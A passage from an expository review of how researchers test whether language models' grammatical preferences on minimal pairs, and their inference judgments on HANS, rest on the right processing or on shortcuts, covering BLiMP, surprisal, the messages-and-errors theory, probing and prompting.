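# Whether language models' correct judgments reflect correct processing: evidence from minimal pairs

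## Correct preferences and the processing behind them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It learns from very large collections of writing to compute how probable each possible next word is. To find out what a model has learned about grammar, researchers often compare its probabilities for two sentences, one correct and one incorrect, that differ in one controlled respect, usually a word or two. Linguists call these sentences a minimal pair. The model passes the test if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. However, it may pass for a reason unrelated to what makes the sentence correct, and many experiments now try to find out when this has happened.

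*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) uses the pair "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Two models could both favour "herself" for different reasons. In the first, the name Katherine, which English speakers usually give to women, raises the probability of the feminine pronoun. The second ignores the name and favours "can't help herself" because that string happened to appear more often in its training text than "can't help himself". Their responses to this pair don't distinguish the two models. Replacing Katherine with Robert does, because the first model switches to "himself" while the second still favours "herself".

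### Probability, surprisal and perplexity

Models process text in tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. At each position a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The chain rule of probability turns these next-token probabilities into the probability of a whole sentence: one multiplies them. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, use the four-word sentence "Every child has studied", with "Every child have studied" as its ungrammatical partner. For the grammatical one the rule gives

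P(Every child has studied) = P(Every) × P(child | Every) × P(has | Every child) × P(studied | Every child has)

where the bar means "given". Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers mostly use two quantities derived from them. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability in context. The perplexity of a token is the inverse of that probability. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

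| Word | Probability given the words before it | Perplexity | Surprisal (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every | 0.01 | 100 | 4.61 |
| child | 0.02 | 50 | 3.91 |
| has | 0.10 | 10 | 2.30 |
| studied | 0.005 | 200 | 5.30 |

Surprisals add up because a logarithm turns a product into a sum. The sentence has a total surprisal of 16.12, which corresponds to a probability of one in ten million. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, which here is 16.12/4 = 4.03, so the perplexity is e^4.03, or about 56. The sentence is as hard to predict as one in which each word came from 56 equally likely candidates. If "have" gets a probability of 0.002 where "has" got 0.10, and "studied" keeps its 0.005, total surprisal rises to 20.03 and perplexity to about 150, so the model prefers the grammatical sentence.

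Perplexity gives rare tokens much more weight than surprisal does. Halving a probability always adds 0.69 to the surprisal, but it adds 5 to the perplexity when the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and 500 when it falls from 0.002 to 0.001.

Averaging log probability over tokens can also change which sentence scores higher when one has more tokens than the other. A sentence with a log probability of −20 over eight tokens has a lower total than one with −19 over seven, but a higher average (−2.50 against −2.71). Most studies of minimal pairs compare totals, but *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark suite, uses the log probability per token.

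### BLiMP, and what a high score leaves open

The best-known collection of such pairs is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*). To build it, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote templates for 67 grammatical contrasts in English and filled them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items, producing 1,000 pairs for each contrast. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and share nearly all their words, because longer sentences and rarer words lower probability regardless of grammar. Crowd workers judged a sample of the pairs, and their majority verdict matched the intended answer in 96.4% of cases. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

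A pair of sentences can mislead when they differ in more than grammaticality. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) compares "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". People write about a "he" far more often than about a Cordelia, so a model that favours the ungrammatical sentence has not necessarily missed the error.

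BLiMP's pairs are much more closely matched than that. On its anaphor agreement sets, which test whether a reflexive pronoun matches the noun it refers back to, OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 scored 99.6%, and individual human judges scored 97.5%. Warstadt and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, which predicts words from counts of strings up to five words long. It scored 47.9%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Counting short strings is therefore a poor explanation of GPT-2's success across the set as a whole.

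Simpler explanations are still possible. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, point out that BLiMP's anaphor sentences contain only one noun before the pronoun. A model can therefore solve them by making the pronoun agree with that noun, without any notion of a subject. The researchers also wrote simple rules by hand for all 67 contrasts, using word order and word endings but ignoring sentence structure. The rules averaged 84.35%, slightly above GPT-2's overall 81.5%. On Zorro, a similar benchmark with a child-sized vocabulary, a rule that always chooses the sentence whose third-last word is "the" solved one contrast perfectly. The researchers could see the sentence templates when they wrote the rules, an advantage GPT-2 did not have. They do not claim that language models contain such rules, but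 the score alone cannot rule them out.

### Naming the reason in advance

A model has a correct preference when it gives the higher probability, or the expected answer, to the right member of a pair. Its processing is correct when the preference comes from the property that makes that member right, rather than from a cue that happens to accompany it. A heuristic is a shortcut that often yields the right answer without using that property. Both imaginary models have a correct preference about Katherine, but only the gender-tracking model has correct processing.

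Saying that a model prefers the correct sentence for the right reason is meaningless until someone specifies the reason. Prins and colleagues connect this problem to confirmation bias, the habit of finding one's own expectations in the evidence. A reader who sees that a model prefers "herself" knows why he would have chosen it and assumes the model chose it for the same reason. Because this explanation is fitted to the result afterwards, hardly any result could count against it. Prins and colleagues propose specifying the expected behaviour first. For instance, if a model sorts sentences into American and British spelling, its decision should depend on the endings "-ize" and "-ise", and an experimenter can check whether it does.

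For Katherine, the hypothesis might be that the preference for "herself" depends on the gender of the subject. This hypothesis makes several predictions that could fail, and each calls for a different kind of evidence. The preference should flip when the subject changes gender, and it should arise at the pronoun. The model should also represent the subject's gender internally before the pronoun appears, and changing that representation should change the output.

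### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest check is a second contrast in which the hypothesised cue and its rival give different answers. Replacing "Katherine" with "Robert" rules out string-counting, but not "agree with the first noun". Testing that rule takes a sentence such as "Katherine's brother can't help himself", and testing "agree with the nearest noun" takes another, such as "The brother of Katherine can't help himself". Tests of inference such as HANS apply the same idea to word overlap.

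The models tested on BLiMP mostly rejected sentences like "Brett knew what many waiters find plates", which suggests a grasp of the link between "what" and a missing object. But they failed on the converse error, "Brett knew that many waiters find", where the object is missing and there is no "what" to account for it. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that the successes did not come from a general rule about the link, and they warn against treating a good score on one contrast as proof of human-like knowledge. A contrast can rule out only the alternative explanations that someone has thought of.

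Another check is to find where in the input the preference arises, because whole-sentence probabilities can hide a mistake. In an invented example, a model gives "is" a probability of 0.04 after "The cats" and "are" only 0.03, so it has the grammar wrong at the verb. But if "numerous" has a probability of 0.001 after "are" and 0.0001 after "is", the model still makes "The cats are numerous" more than seven times as probable as "The cats is numerous". Warstadt and colleagues raise this possibility. They also found that in Transformer-XL, another model they tested, the rest of the sentence often overturned the choice at the critical word. Measures of how much of a preference rests on the decisive, or "pivotal", tokens build on the same idea. However, a preference can arise at the right word through incorrect processing. The string-counting model's preference also arises at "herself", where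 the hypothesis predicts it should.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token as it processes a sentence. They can train a small additional model, called a probe, to predict a property such as gender from these activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the language model may not use it. For example, a network may encode a subject's gender and still produce pronouns based on frequency. Warstadt and colleagues also note that once a classifier has been trained to judge acceptability, nobody can say how much of its knowledge was already in the language model and how much it learned from its labelled examples.

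Only an intervention directly tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The experimenter alters the activation, for example so that it encodes a masculine subject instead of Katherine, and checks whether the output changes from "herself" to "himself". If it does, that activation influences the choice. This is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence for causation, but the experimenter can still misidentify the cause, because an edit may disturb more than its target. Also, the subject is the only noun in "Katherine can't help herself", so a model that matches the pronoun to the subject and a model that matches it to any available noun would respond to the edit in the same way. Distinguishing them requires intervening on sentences with two nouns, which again requires a good contrast.

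### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

All this assumes that we know which sentence the model prefers, but the two common ways to find out sometimes disagree. One is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, as above. The other is to ask the model a question such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" or "Which of these two sentences is better?"

To answer a question about grammaticality, a model has to know the grammar, connect the word "grammatical" with the right property, and report the result in the required form. Hu and colleagues imagine a model that was never trained on the word "grammatical". It would have the same knowledge of sentence structure but could not answer. Asking about single sentences further distorts the results, since models tend to answer "yes" whatever the sentence.

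In 2023, Hu and Levy measured the gap between models' probabilities and their answers to direct questions. They tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation, and used 735 minimal pairs for the syntax part. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best accuracy. Direct questions did better when the prompt showed both sentences than when it showed one. In general, the answers matched the probabilities less closely when the task was less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompt does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge in question.

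A model may be able to explain a rule but not apply it. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between the grammatical "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and the ungrammatical "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes". It reasoned by paraphrasing and chose the wrong one. The researchers guess that the paraphrases blurred the position of "only", which determines whether "ever" is allowed. GPT-4o chose correctly on 93.6% of pairs of this general kind when the prompt included a short, model-written explanation of the relevant rule, and on 74.3% when the explanation was of an unrelated rule.

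The advice to trust a model's probabilities over its answers was based on older models, and it no longer holds in general. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Below 70 billion, probabilities gave better accuracy; from 70 billion upwards, asking the model directly did. Both methods were accurate on the whole, but they agreed poorly about individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Song and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers were introspective. If a model's answers reported on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage.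 This null result does not rule out introspection, but it gives no support to the idea that we can learn about a model's processing by asking it.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that asking some of the larger models questions was much more accurate than comparing the probabilities they assign to sentences. The sentences in each of his 282 pairs differ only in emphasis. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Comparing probabilities was more accurate than chance in all 17 models and more accurate than questions in the small ones, but the highest score, 95.3%, came from asking Gemma 4 31B to choose between the two sentences. Pasternak suggests that comparing probabilities is less reliable here because models rarely produce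 capitals or boldface unprompted, so the marking itself is improbable. When he replaced the usual markers with random punctuation, which is even more unusual, accuracy fell further for probabilities than for forced choice, as his explanation predicts.

He also tested whether a model could score well without using the question, since nouns are more likely to be emphasized than words like "the". With the context removed, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so the pairs contain a usable bias. Their scores with the context were far higher, and the bias alone cannot explain them.

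## What a probability difference within a pair can show

A sentence can be more probable than its partner because it is grammatical, or because people more often have reason to express its meaning. These influences oppose each other in Hu and colleagues' example about Cordelia and the store. Their theory of how the two combine lets researchers calculate when a difference in probability reflects grammar.

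### Messages and errors

The theory describes how text comes into existence. A writer has a message m to express and puts it into words, either following the rules of the language (G = 1) or making at least one error (G = 0). The probability of a string of words s adds up every route by which a writer could have arrived at it:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over all messages m and both values g of G. P(m) is how often people want to express m, P(g | m) is how often they express it with or without an error, depending on g, and P(s | m, g) is how likely they are to then write exactly s.

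Hu and colleagues assume that every message has exactly one grammatical wording and that every grammatical string expresses exactly one message. English doesn't fit either assumption, since "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event, and many sentences have more than one meaning. The researchers therefore define a message to include both the choice of wording and all the meanings an ambiguous string can have. As a result, their theory can't separate the readings of an ambiguous sentence. A string is grammatical if it is the error-free wording of some message, and ungrammatical otherwise.

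Errors are rare and usually leave most of the sentence intact. In the theory, a writer makes each further error with a small probability ε, and there are K different errors to make at each step. Given the message m, a particular string that lies D errors away from the grammatical wording then has a probability of about

(1 − ε) × (ε/K)^D

With D = 0 this is the probability of getting the sentence right. Each error multiplies the probability by ε/K.

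Two more assumptions keep the mathematics simple. The first is that the error rate varies much less between messages than the messages' probability does. The second is that the strings under study do not closely resemble far more probable sentences. If they did, errors in writing those sentences would account for much of the strings' probability.

### Eight sentences about moons

Hu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the eight strings formed by choosing one word from each of {The, A}, {moon, moons} and {emerge, emerges}. Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". The other five, such as "The moon emerge" and "A moons emerges", are ungrammatical. Swapping one word for its alternative counts as one error.

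The researchers call a pair "meaning-matched" if the ungrammatical string almost certainly expresses the same message as the grammatical one, and minimal if, in addition, only one error separates the two. This is stricter than the usual definition of a minimal pair, which requires only that the sentences differ in one controlled respect. The researchers don't follow their stricter definition when they count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings. They pair "The moon emerge" with both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges" because each is one swap away. But "The moon emerge" can't almost certainly express both messages, so at most one of these pairs fits their definition.

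GPT-2 assigns the three grammatical strings a lower surprisal on average than the five ungrammatical ones, but it gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge". People write about a single moon far more often than about several, which raises the probability of strings with "moon" even when the verb is wrong. A benchmark would record an agreement error for this pair, although the strings differ by a single letter and the model may be sensitive to agreement.

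### When the message cancels

Suppose that both members of a pair express the same message m and that the incorrect one, s′, contains one error. Then

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(m)

and dividing the first line by the second leaves

P(s) / P(s′) ≈ K/ε

The probability of the message cancels out, so with the invented values ε = 0.01 and K = 10, the correct sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the incorrect one, whether its content is common or bizarre. A benchmark can therefore use silly sentences, provided both members of a pair are equally silly.

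If the two strings express different messages, m for the correct one and m′ for the incorrect one, their probabilities stay in the formula:

P(s) / P(s′) ≈ (K/ε) × P(m) / P(m′)

The table applies this formula to a model for which an error divides a sentence's probability by 1,000. The last column is for an imaginary model in which errors don't affect probability, so the ratio depends only on the messages. A ratio above 1 means that the model assigns the correct sentence the higher probability.

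| P(m) / P(m′) | Ratio if an error costs a factor of 1,000 | Ratio if errors cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

In the bottom row, the incorrect sentence's message is 10,000 times as probable as the correct one's. The error lowers the incorrect sentence's probability by a factor of only 1,000, so that sentence is still ten times as probable as the correct one. "The moon emerge" would be an example if people write about one moon 10,000 times as often as about several.

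The top row is more worrying for anyone who relies on benchmark scores. The correct sentence there also has the more probable message, so the model without any grammar passes. It would score 100% on a benchmark made up of such pairs. A confounded pair can therefore understate or overstate a model's grammatical competence, and the result doesn't show which.

### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the theory and tested them on about 280,000 existing sentence pairs in English and Chinese, including those in BLiMP. For English they used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters. For Chinese they used another small GPT-2 and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

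The researchers predicted that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair would be positively correlated across pairs, because their theory says that an ungrammatical string gets most of its probability from the message it garbles. If probability depended on grammaticality alone, all ungrammatical strings would have about the same probability, close to zero. The correlation was strongly positive for every model and dataset. The researchers also predicted that it would be weaker for pairs whose sentences differ more in meaning. They measured this difference with a separate network that turns sentences into lists of numbers, which are closer together for sentences with similar meanings. In both languages, the correlation generally weakened as the distance grew.

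Similar probabilities within a pair support the claim that content affects probability, but they are not evidence that the models have learned any grammar. The sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so even a model that used only the frequency of each word would give them similar probabilities.

The prediction about human judgments is more informative. Hu and colleagues assume that people's ratings of a sentence depend on how plausible its message is and how many errors it contains. Plausibility cancels within a matched pair, as it does for the model, so the gap between the two human ratings should be larger where the gap between the two log probabilities is larger. The ratings came from earlier studies in which native speakers judged each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. The English sentences came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* (1,883 pairs) and the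 Chinese ones from a syntax textbook (213 pairs).

The two sentences in some of these pairs have little in common. One pair sets a grammatical sentence about apples that fell "just a short fall to the lower deck" against the ungrammatical "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs with the fewest differences in spelling, roughly three quarters of the total. Among these pairs, the gaps in log probability correlated with the gaps in human ratings in both languages.

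The correlation weakened with distance in meaning for English, as the theory predicts, but showed no clear trend for Chinese. The researchers suggest that the Chinese pairs vary too little in distance, or that their measure of meaning works less well in Chinese. The small sample alone may explain the result, because they sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by distance, which left about 16 Chinese pairs in each, too few for a reliable correlation.

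### Why no threshold separates good sentences from bad

The remaining prediction concerns unpaired sentences. Leivada, Dentella and Günther argued in 2024 that if probability reflects grammaticality, there should be a probability cut-off that separates grammatical sentences above it from ungrammatical ones below. Researchers have found no such cut-off. People can judge a sentence without seeing a second version of it, so Leivada and colleagues consider a model's need for a comparison already "an inherent discrepancy from humans".

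Hu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts the failure. In a mixed pool, grammatical sentences about unusual things are compared with ungrammatical sentences about ordinary things. An error that makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable lowers its natural log probability by 6.9. One additional word with a probability of 0.001 lowers it by the same amount, and sentences often differ by many words.

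A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the log probabilities of messages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and an error always lowers a sentence's log probability by 6.9. The model then chooses correctly in every matched pair. But if we draw a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence at random, the grammatical one has the higher probability only about 69% of the time.

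No cut-off in raw probability can separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones if a model gives any ungrammatical string a probability above zero. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so at most ten million strings can have a probability of one in ten million or more. The number of grammatical sentences is infinite, because there is no longest one. Infinitely many grammatical sentences must therefore be less probable than the ungrammatical string.

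This argument doesn't apply to scores that correct for length, and researchers have long used such corrections. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2017), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, adjusted probabilities for sentence length and word frequency to predict how acceptable people find a sentence, with encouraging results for several of their models. One such score is the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR). For a sentence of N words it is

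SLOR(s) = (1/N) × Σ [log P(word | words before it) − log P(word)]

where P(word) is the word's overall frequency. It measures how much more probable the context makes each word, on average.

Hu and colleagues tried SLOR and four other scores, including raw log probability and average log probability per token, on pooled English sentences. They measured how well each score separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscores a random ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. SLOR and average log probability per token did best, but no score had an AUC above 0.75 with either model.

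Accuracy on the pairs was about 80%. AUC is also a rate of correct comparisons, but between randomly paired sentences instead of matched ones, so the two can be compared. Random pairing lowered the best scores less than one might have expected.

The reply shows that the lack of a probability threshold between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences isn't evidence against grammatical knowledge. It isn't evidence for such knowledge either, because a model that knew no grammar would also separate the sentences badly. Leivada and colleagues are also right that people can judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, which a probability alone doesn't allow. Hu and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that a fair test has to suit the architecture of the person or model being tested.

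### Failing a pair without having the fault

Minimal pairs had already caused a related problem in machine translation. In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) tested English–German systems for two errors that such systems almost never make. One is overusing the vague noun "Ding" ("thing"). The other is using the genitive after prepositions that require the dative, which Germans sometimes do when they try too hard to be correct.

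Vamvas and Sennrich made pairs by introducing these errors into human translations, then compared the probabilities that the systems gave to the two versions. A small system trained to imitate a larger one gave the higher probability to the version with "Ding" in 5.3% of pairs and to the version with the false genitive in 8.8%. Anyone who judged the system's own translations by these figures would conclude that it has two faults it doesn't have. Vamvas and Sennrich call such results false positives.

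The human translations cause the problem. For "Yesterday evening, the committee wanted to vote on the appointment", the system's own translation renders "appointment" as "Ernennung" and has an average log probability of −0.09 per token. The human translator chose "Personalie" and also translated "committee" differently, which is good German but scores only −3.61. Replacing "Personalie" with "Ding" raises the score to −2.34, so the system fails the pair. But replacing "Ernennung" with "Ding" in the system's own translation lowers the score from −0.09 to −1.25. The system gives "Ding" a low probability, but it gives "Personalie" an even lower one.

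When Vamvas and Sennrich rebuilt the pairs from machine translations, the small system's apparent error rates dropped to 1.3% for "Ding" and 0.4% for the genitive. The rate for omitted clauses fell from 28.7% to 13.7%. Translation systems do sometimes omit clauses, so the new pairs still detected a real weakness.

Machine translations tend to lack difficult constructions, and the released set of machine-written genitive pairs has only 635 examples, compared with 3,404 from human translations. A system may do well on machine-written pairs because they leave out the sentences that would be difficult for it. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine-written pairs for predicting what a system will produce, and human-written pairs for testing how it handles unusual text.

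Later benchmarks have checked their pairs more carefully. For *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian counterpart to BLiMP, annotators saw both sentences along with the grammatical feature that was supposed to distinguish them. They had to reject a pair if it was implausible, if both sentences were grammatical, or if more than one feature changed. Such checks should remove many of the message confounds that Hu and colleagues describe. They help less with false positives of the "Personalie" kind, because a pair can differ only in the intended feature and still use words that the model would never have produced.

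### Likelihood and grammaticality inside the model

The linguist Roni Katzir made a more fundamental objection in 2023, arguing that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models, which makes them poor theories of human language. Noam Chomsky illustrated this distinction in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is improbable but grammatical. Conversely, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this slip because the plural "cabinets" stands next to the verb. Katzir gave examples of prompts on which a model prefers a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one.

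Hu and colleagues agree that probability and grammaticality differ. Their defence of minimal pairs depends on this difference, because a pair is useful precisely when its two sentences express equally likely messages. They also point out that Katzir himself, in later work with colleagues, accepts that probability can sometimes be informative about grammaticality. But this reply concerns what researchers can infer from probabilities, and it doesn't establish that a model distinguishes probability from grammaticality.

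Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for the distinction between grammaticality and likelihood in the models' activations. They took 50,000 sentences from books and newspapers, damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies. On separate test sentences that were all grammatical but not all plausible, the probe was worse than string probability at picking out the plausible ones, as one would hope if it measured grammar rather than likelihood.

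The probe also transferred to languages other than English, and its results in Dutch fit the theory of messages well. With Gemma-2-9B, the AUC on pooled Dutch sentences was 0.73 for the probe and 0.63 for probability. But within pairs, where the message largely cancels out, probability was slightly ahead, with 86% correct against the probe's 84%. The other three models tested on Dutch showed the same reversal. In Chinese, however, the probe did better on pairs as well.

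Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, reached a similar conclusion with 25 models and an even simpler probe, the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They found a separation that properties such as plausibility couldn't fully explain. As a control, they read the activations one token before the point where a sentence becomes ungrammatical. The probe then scored within three percentage points of one trained on randomly shuffled labels, as it should if it detects the error and not something else about the sentences.

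These results make it hard to argue that language models have no information at all about the distinction. But neither experiment shows that a model uses this information when it computes a probability.

The theory of messages can't settle whether a model's correct judgments reflect correct processing. The theory describes how people write in terms of messages and errors, but a network can learn the resulting probabilities without representing either. If two networks give every string the same probability, the theory can't distinguish them, even if they compute those probabilities differently.

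Hu and colleagues' derivation assumes that a model has learned the probabilities of real text fairly accurately, a premise that a critic could reasonably reject. If it holds, the preference for "Katherine can't help herself" over "Katherine can't help himself" reflects grammar, because both sentences most likely express the same message about Katherine. This conclusion would be wrong for the string-counting model, whose probabilities are inaccurate.

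Matching the messages also does not rule out a shortcut such as "agree with the first noun", which does not depend on how common a message is.

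## Inference tests that expose shortcuts

To rule out a shortcut, researchers need a second contrast, like the sentence about Katherine's brother, on which the shortcut and the real rule give different answers. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works even for systems that only return text.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a premise entails any sentence made from its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, separate these two explanations by swapping the nouns in the premise. "The actor was paid by the judge" still contains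 every word of "The actor paid the judge" but doesn't entail it.

### HANS and its three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three heuristics. A model using the lexical overlap heuristic judges that a premise entails every hypothesis made from its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, the hypothesis must also be an unbroken stretch of the premise, and under the constituent heuristic, that stretch must form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

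| Heuristic | Pair for which it gives the right answer | Pair for which it gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The banker near the judge saw the actor" → "The banker saw the actor" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
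| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

The researchers had reason to expect these heuristics because most NLI models of the time learned from MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs. The lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer for 2,158 of these pairs and the wrong answer for only 261. In about half of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second shortcut based on negation and keep the overlap heuristic.

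For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates that support it and five that contradict it, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any role, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" as absurd without considering the premise.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. The best was BERT, a Google model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its scores on HANS were very uneven, whereas guessing would give about 50% in every cell.

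| Heuristic | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is right | BERT's accuracy where the heuristic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The other three models scored between 1% and 11% where the heuristics fail. BERT averages 55% over all six cells, close to what guessing would produce, but guessing would not produce a score of 4% on thousands of pairs. Scores far below chance are evidence that the model follows a wrong rule.

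The sum of the two accuracies in a row also shows how much a model's answers depend on whether the hypothesis follows. If a model says "entailment" equally often whether or not the hypothesis follows, the sum is 100%. For example, a model that says "entailment" 70% of the time in both cases scores 70% when the hypothesis follows and 30% when it doesn't. BERT's sums are 111%, 103% and 114%, so its answers depended only slightly on whether the hypothesis followed.

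All pairs in HANS have complete overlap, so HANS alone can't distinguish a model that relies on overlap from one that answers "entailment" to everything. BERT's 84% score on MNLI rules out the second possibility, because MNLI has three possible answers and a model that always gave the same one couldn't have scored that high.

HANS is also hard for people. Crowd workers scored 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on pairs with entailment (75%) and without (77%), so the heuristics are unlikely to explain their errors.

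### What BERT could learn from more examples

BERT's failure shows that it didn't apply the right rule generally, but it may still have had the information the rule requires. Yoav Goldberg had earlier found that BERT was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet BERT scored 0% on pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues concluded that training on MNLI had done too little to make BERT use this information for inference.

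The researchers then added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT now scored 100% in all six cells. It could have learned the right rule or merely memorised the templates, so they repeated the training with some templates left out. BERT still scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects when it had seen no such pairs in training.

BERT did much worse on passives. When the only passives in the added training examples were ones whose hypothesis did not follow from the premise, BERT rejected every passive test case whose hypothesis did follow, such as inferring "The tourists supported the authors" from "The authors were supported by the tourists". It had accepted all of these cases before the extra training. McCoy and colleagues suspect that BERT had learned to treat any passive premise as a case of non-entailment, which would be a new shortcut picked up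 from examples meant to discourage shortcuts.

The researchers also tried comparative sentences from another research group, in which the same words again appear in a different order. Training on all the HANS templates raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short pairs without entailment, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. BERT could therefore score perfectly on HANS without having mastered word order in general.

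A model may still use a similar shortcut when it no longer sees words. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) discusses models trained on graphs that represent who does what to whom. The graphs for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share many elements. A model might learn to count the shared elements instead of checking their roles, although the paper presents this only as a possibility.

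### HANS scores since 2019

Models like BERT still fail HANS after ordinary training. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% where the three heuristics fail. The most successful method for discouraging shortcuts without harming accuracy on entailment raised these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%. Results also vary between training runs. The 9.5%, for lexical overlap, is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) used HANS to show that models with similar scores on ordinary test sets can generalize very differently. Another copy of the same network design may therefore score better or worse on HANS.

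Larger models can attempt HANS without NLI training, from instructions or a few solved examples in the prompt. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that its 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% without examples and 73.2% with several. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested six Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models did poorly without examples and much better with even one, and the gains levelled off at around ten. To check for memorisation, the researchers searched the training data of two of their own Llama-style models and found almost no text from HANS.

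These improvements are hard to interpret from overall scores. A score of 73% could mean 73% on both kinds of pair, or 98% where the heuristics work and 48% where they fail. Models may learn the task from the examples in the prompt, but they may also learn that overlap is unreliable here, much as BERT did from the 30,000 additional training pairs.

Developers of large models rarely report NLI scores, so evidence about newer systems comes mostly from related tests. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), models tended to do better at inferences about metaphors when premise and hypothesis overlapped more. But the sentences with more overlap also tended to be shorter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

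*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests 29 models, some of them recent, on inferences that depend on probability words. Gemma 4 31B had the highest overall accuracy, at 81.8%. But only nine models beat chance on a separate measure called the floor, where random answers score 0.5. Gemma scored 0.675 on this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.642 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570. These results show that overall accuracy can still obscure how a model arrives at its answers, although the benchmark doesn't test word overlap.

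### Sentences with "so … that"

*Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) applies the logic of HANS to sentences that look even more alike. The paper uses Construction Grammar, a theory that treats grammatical patterns, much like words, as pairings of form and meaning called constructions. The pattern "so … that" belongs to at least three constructions.

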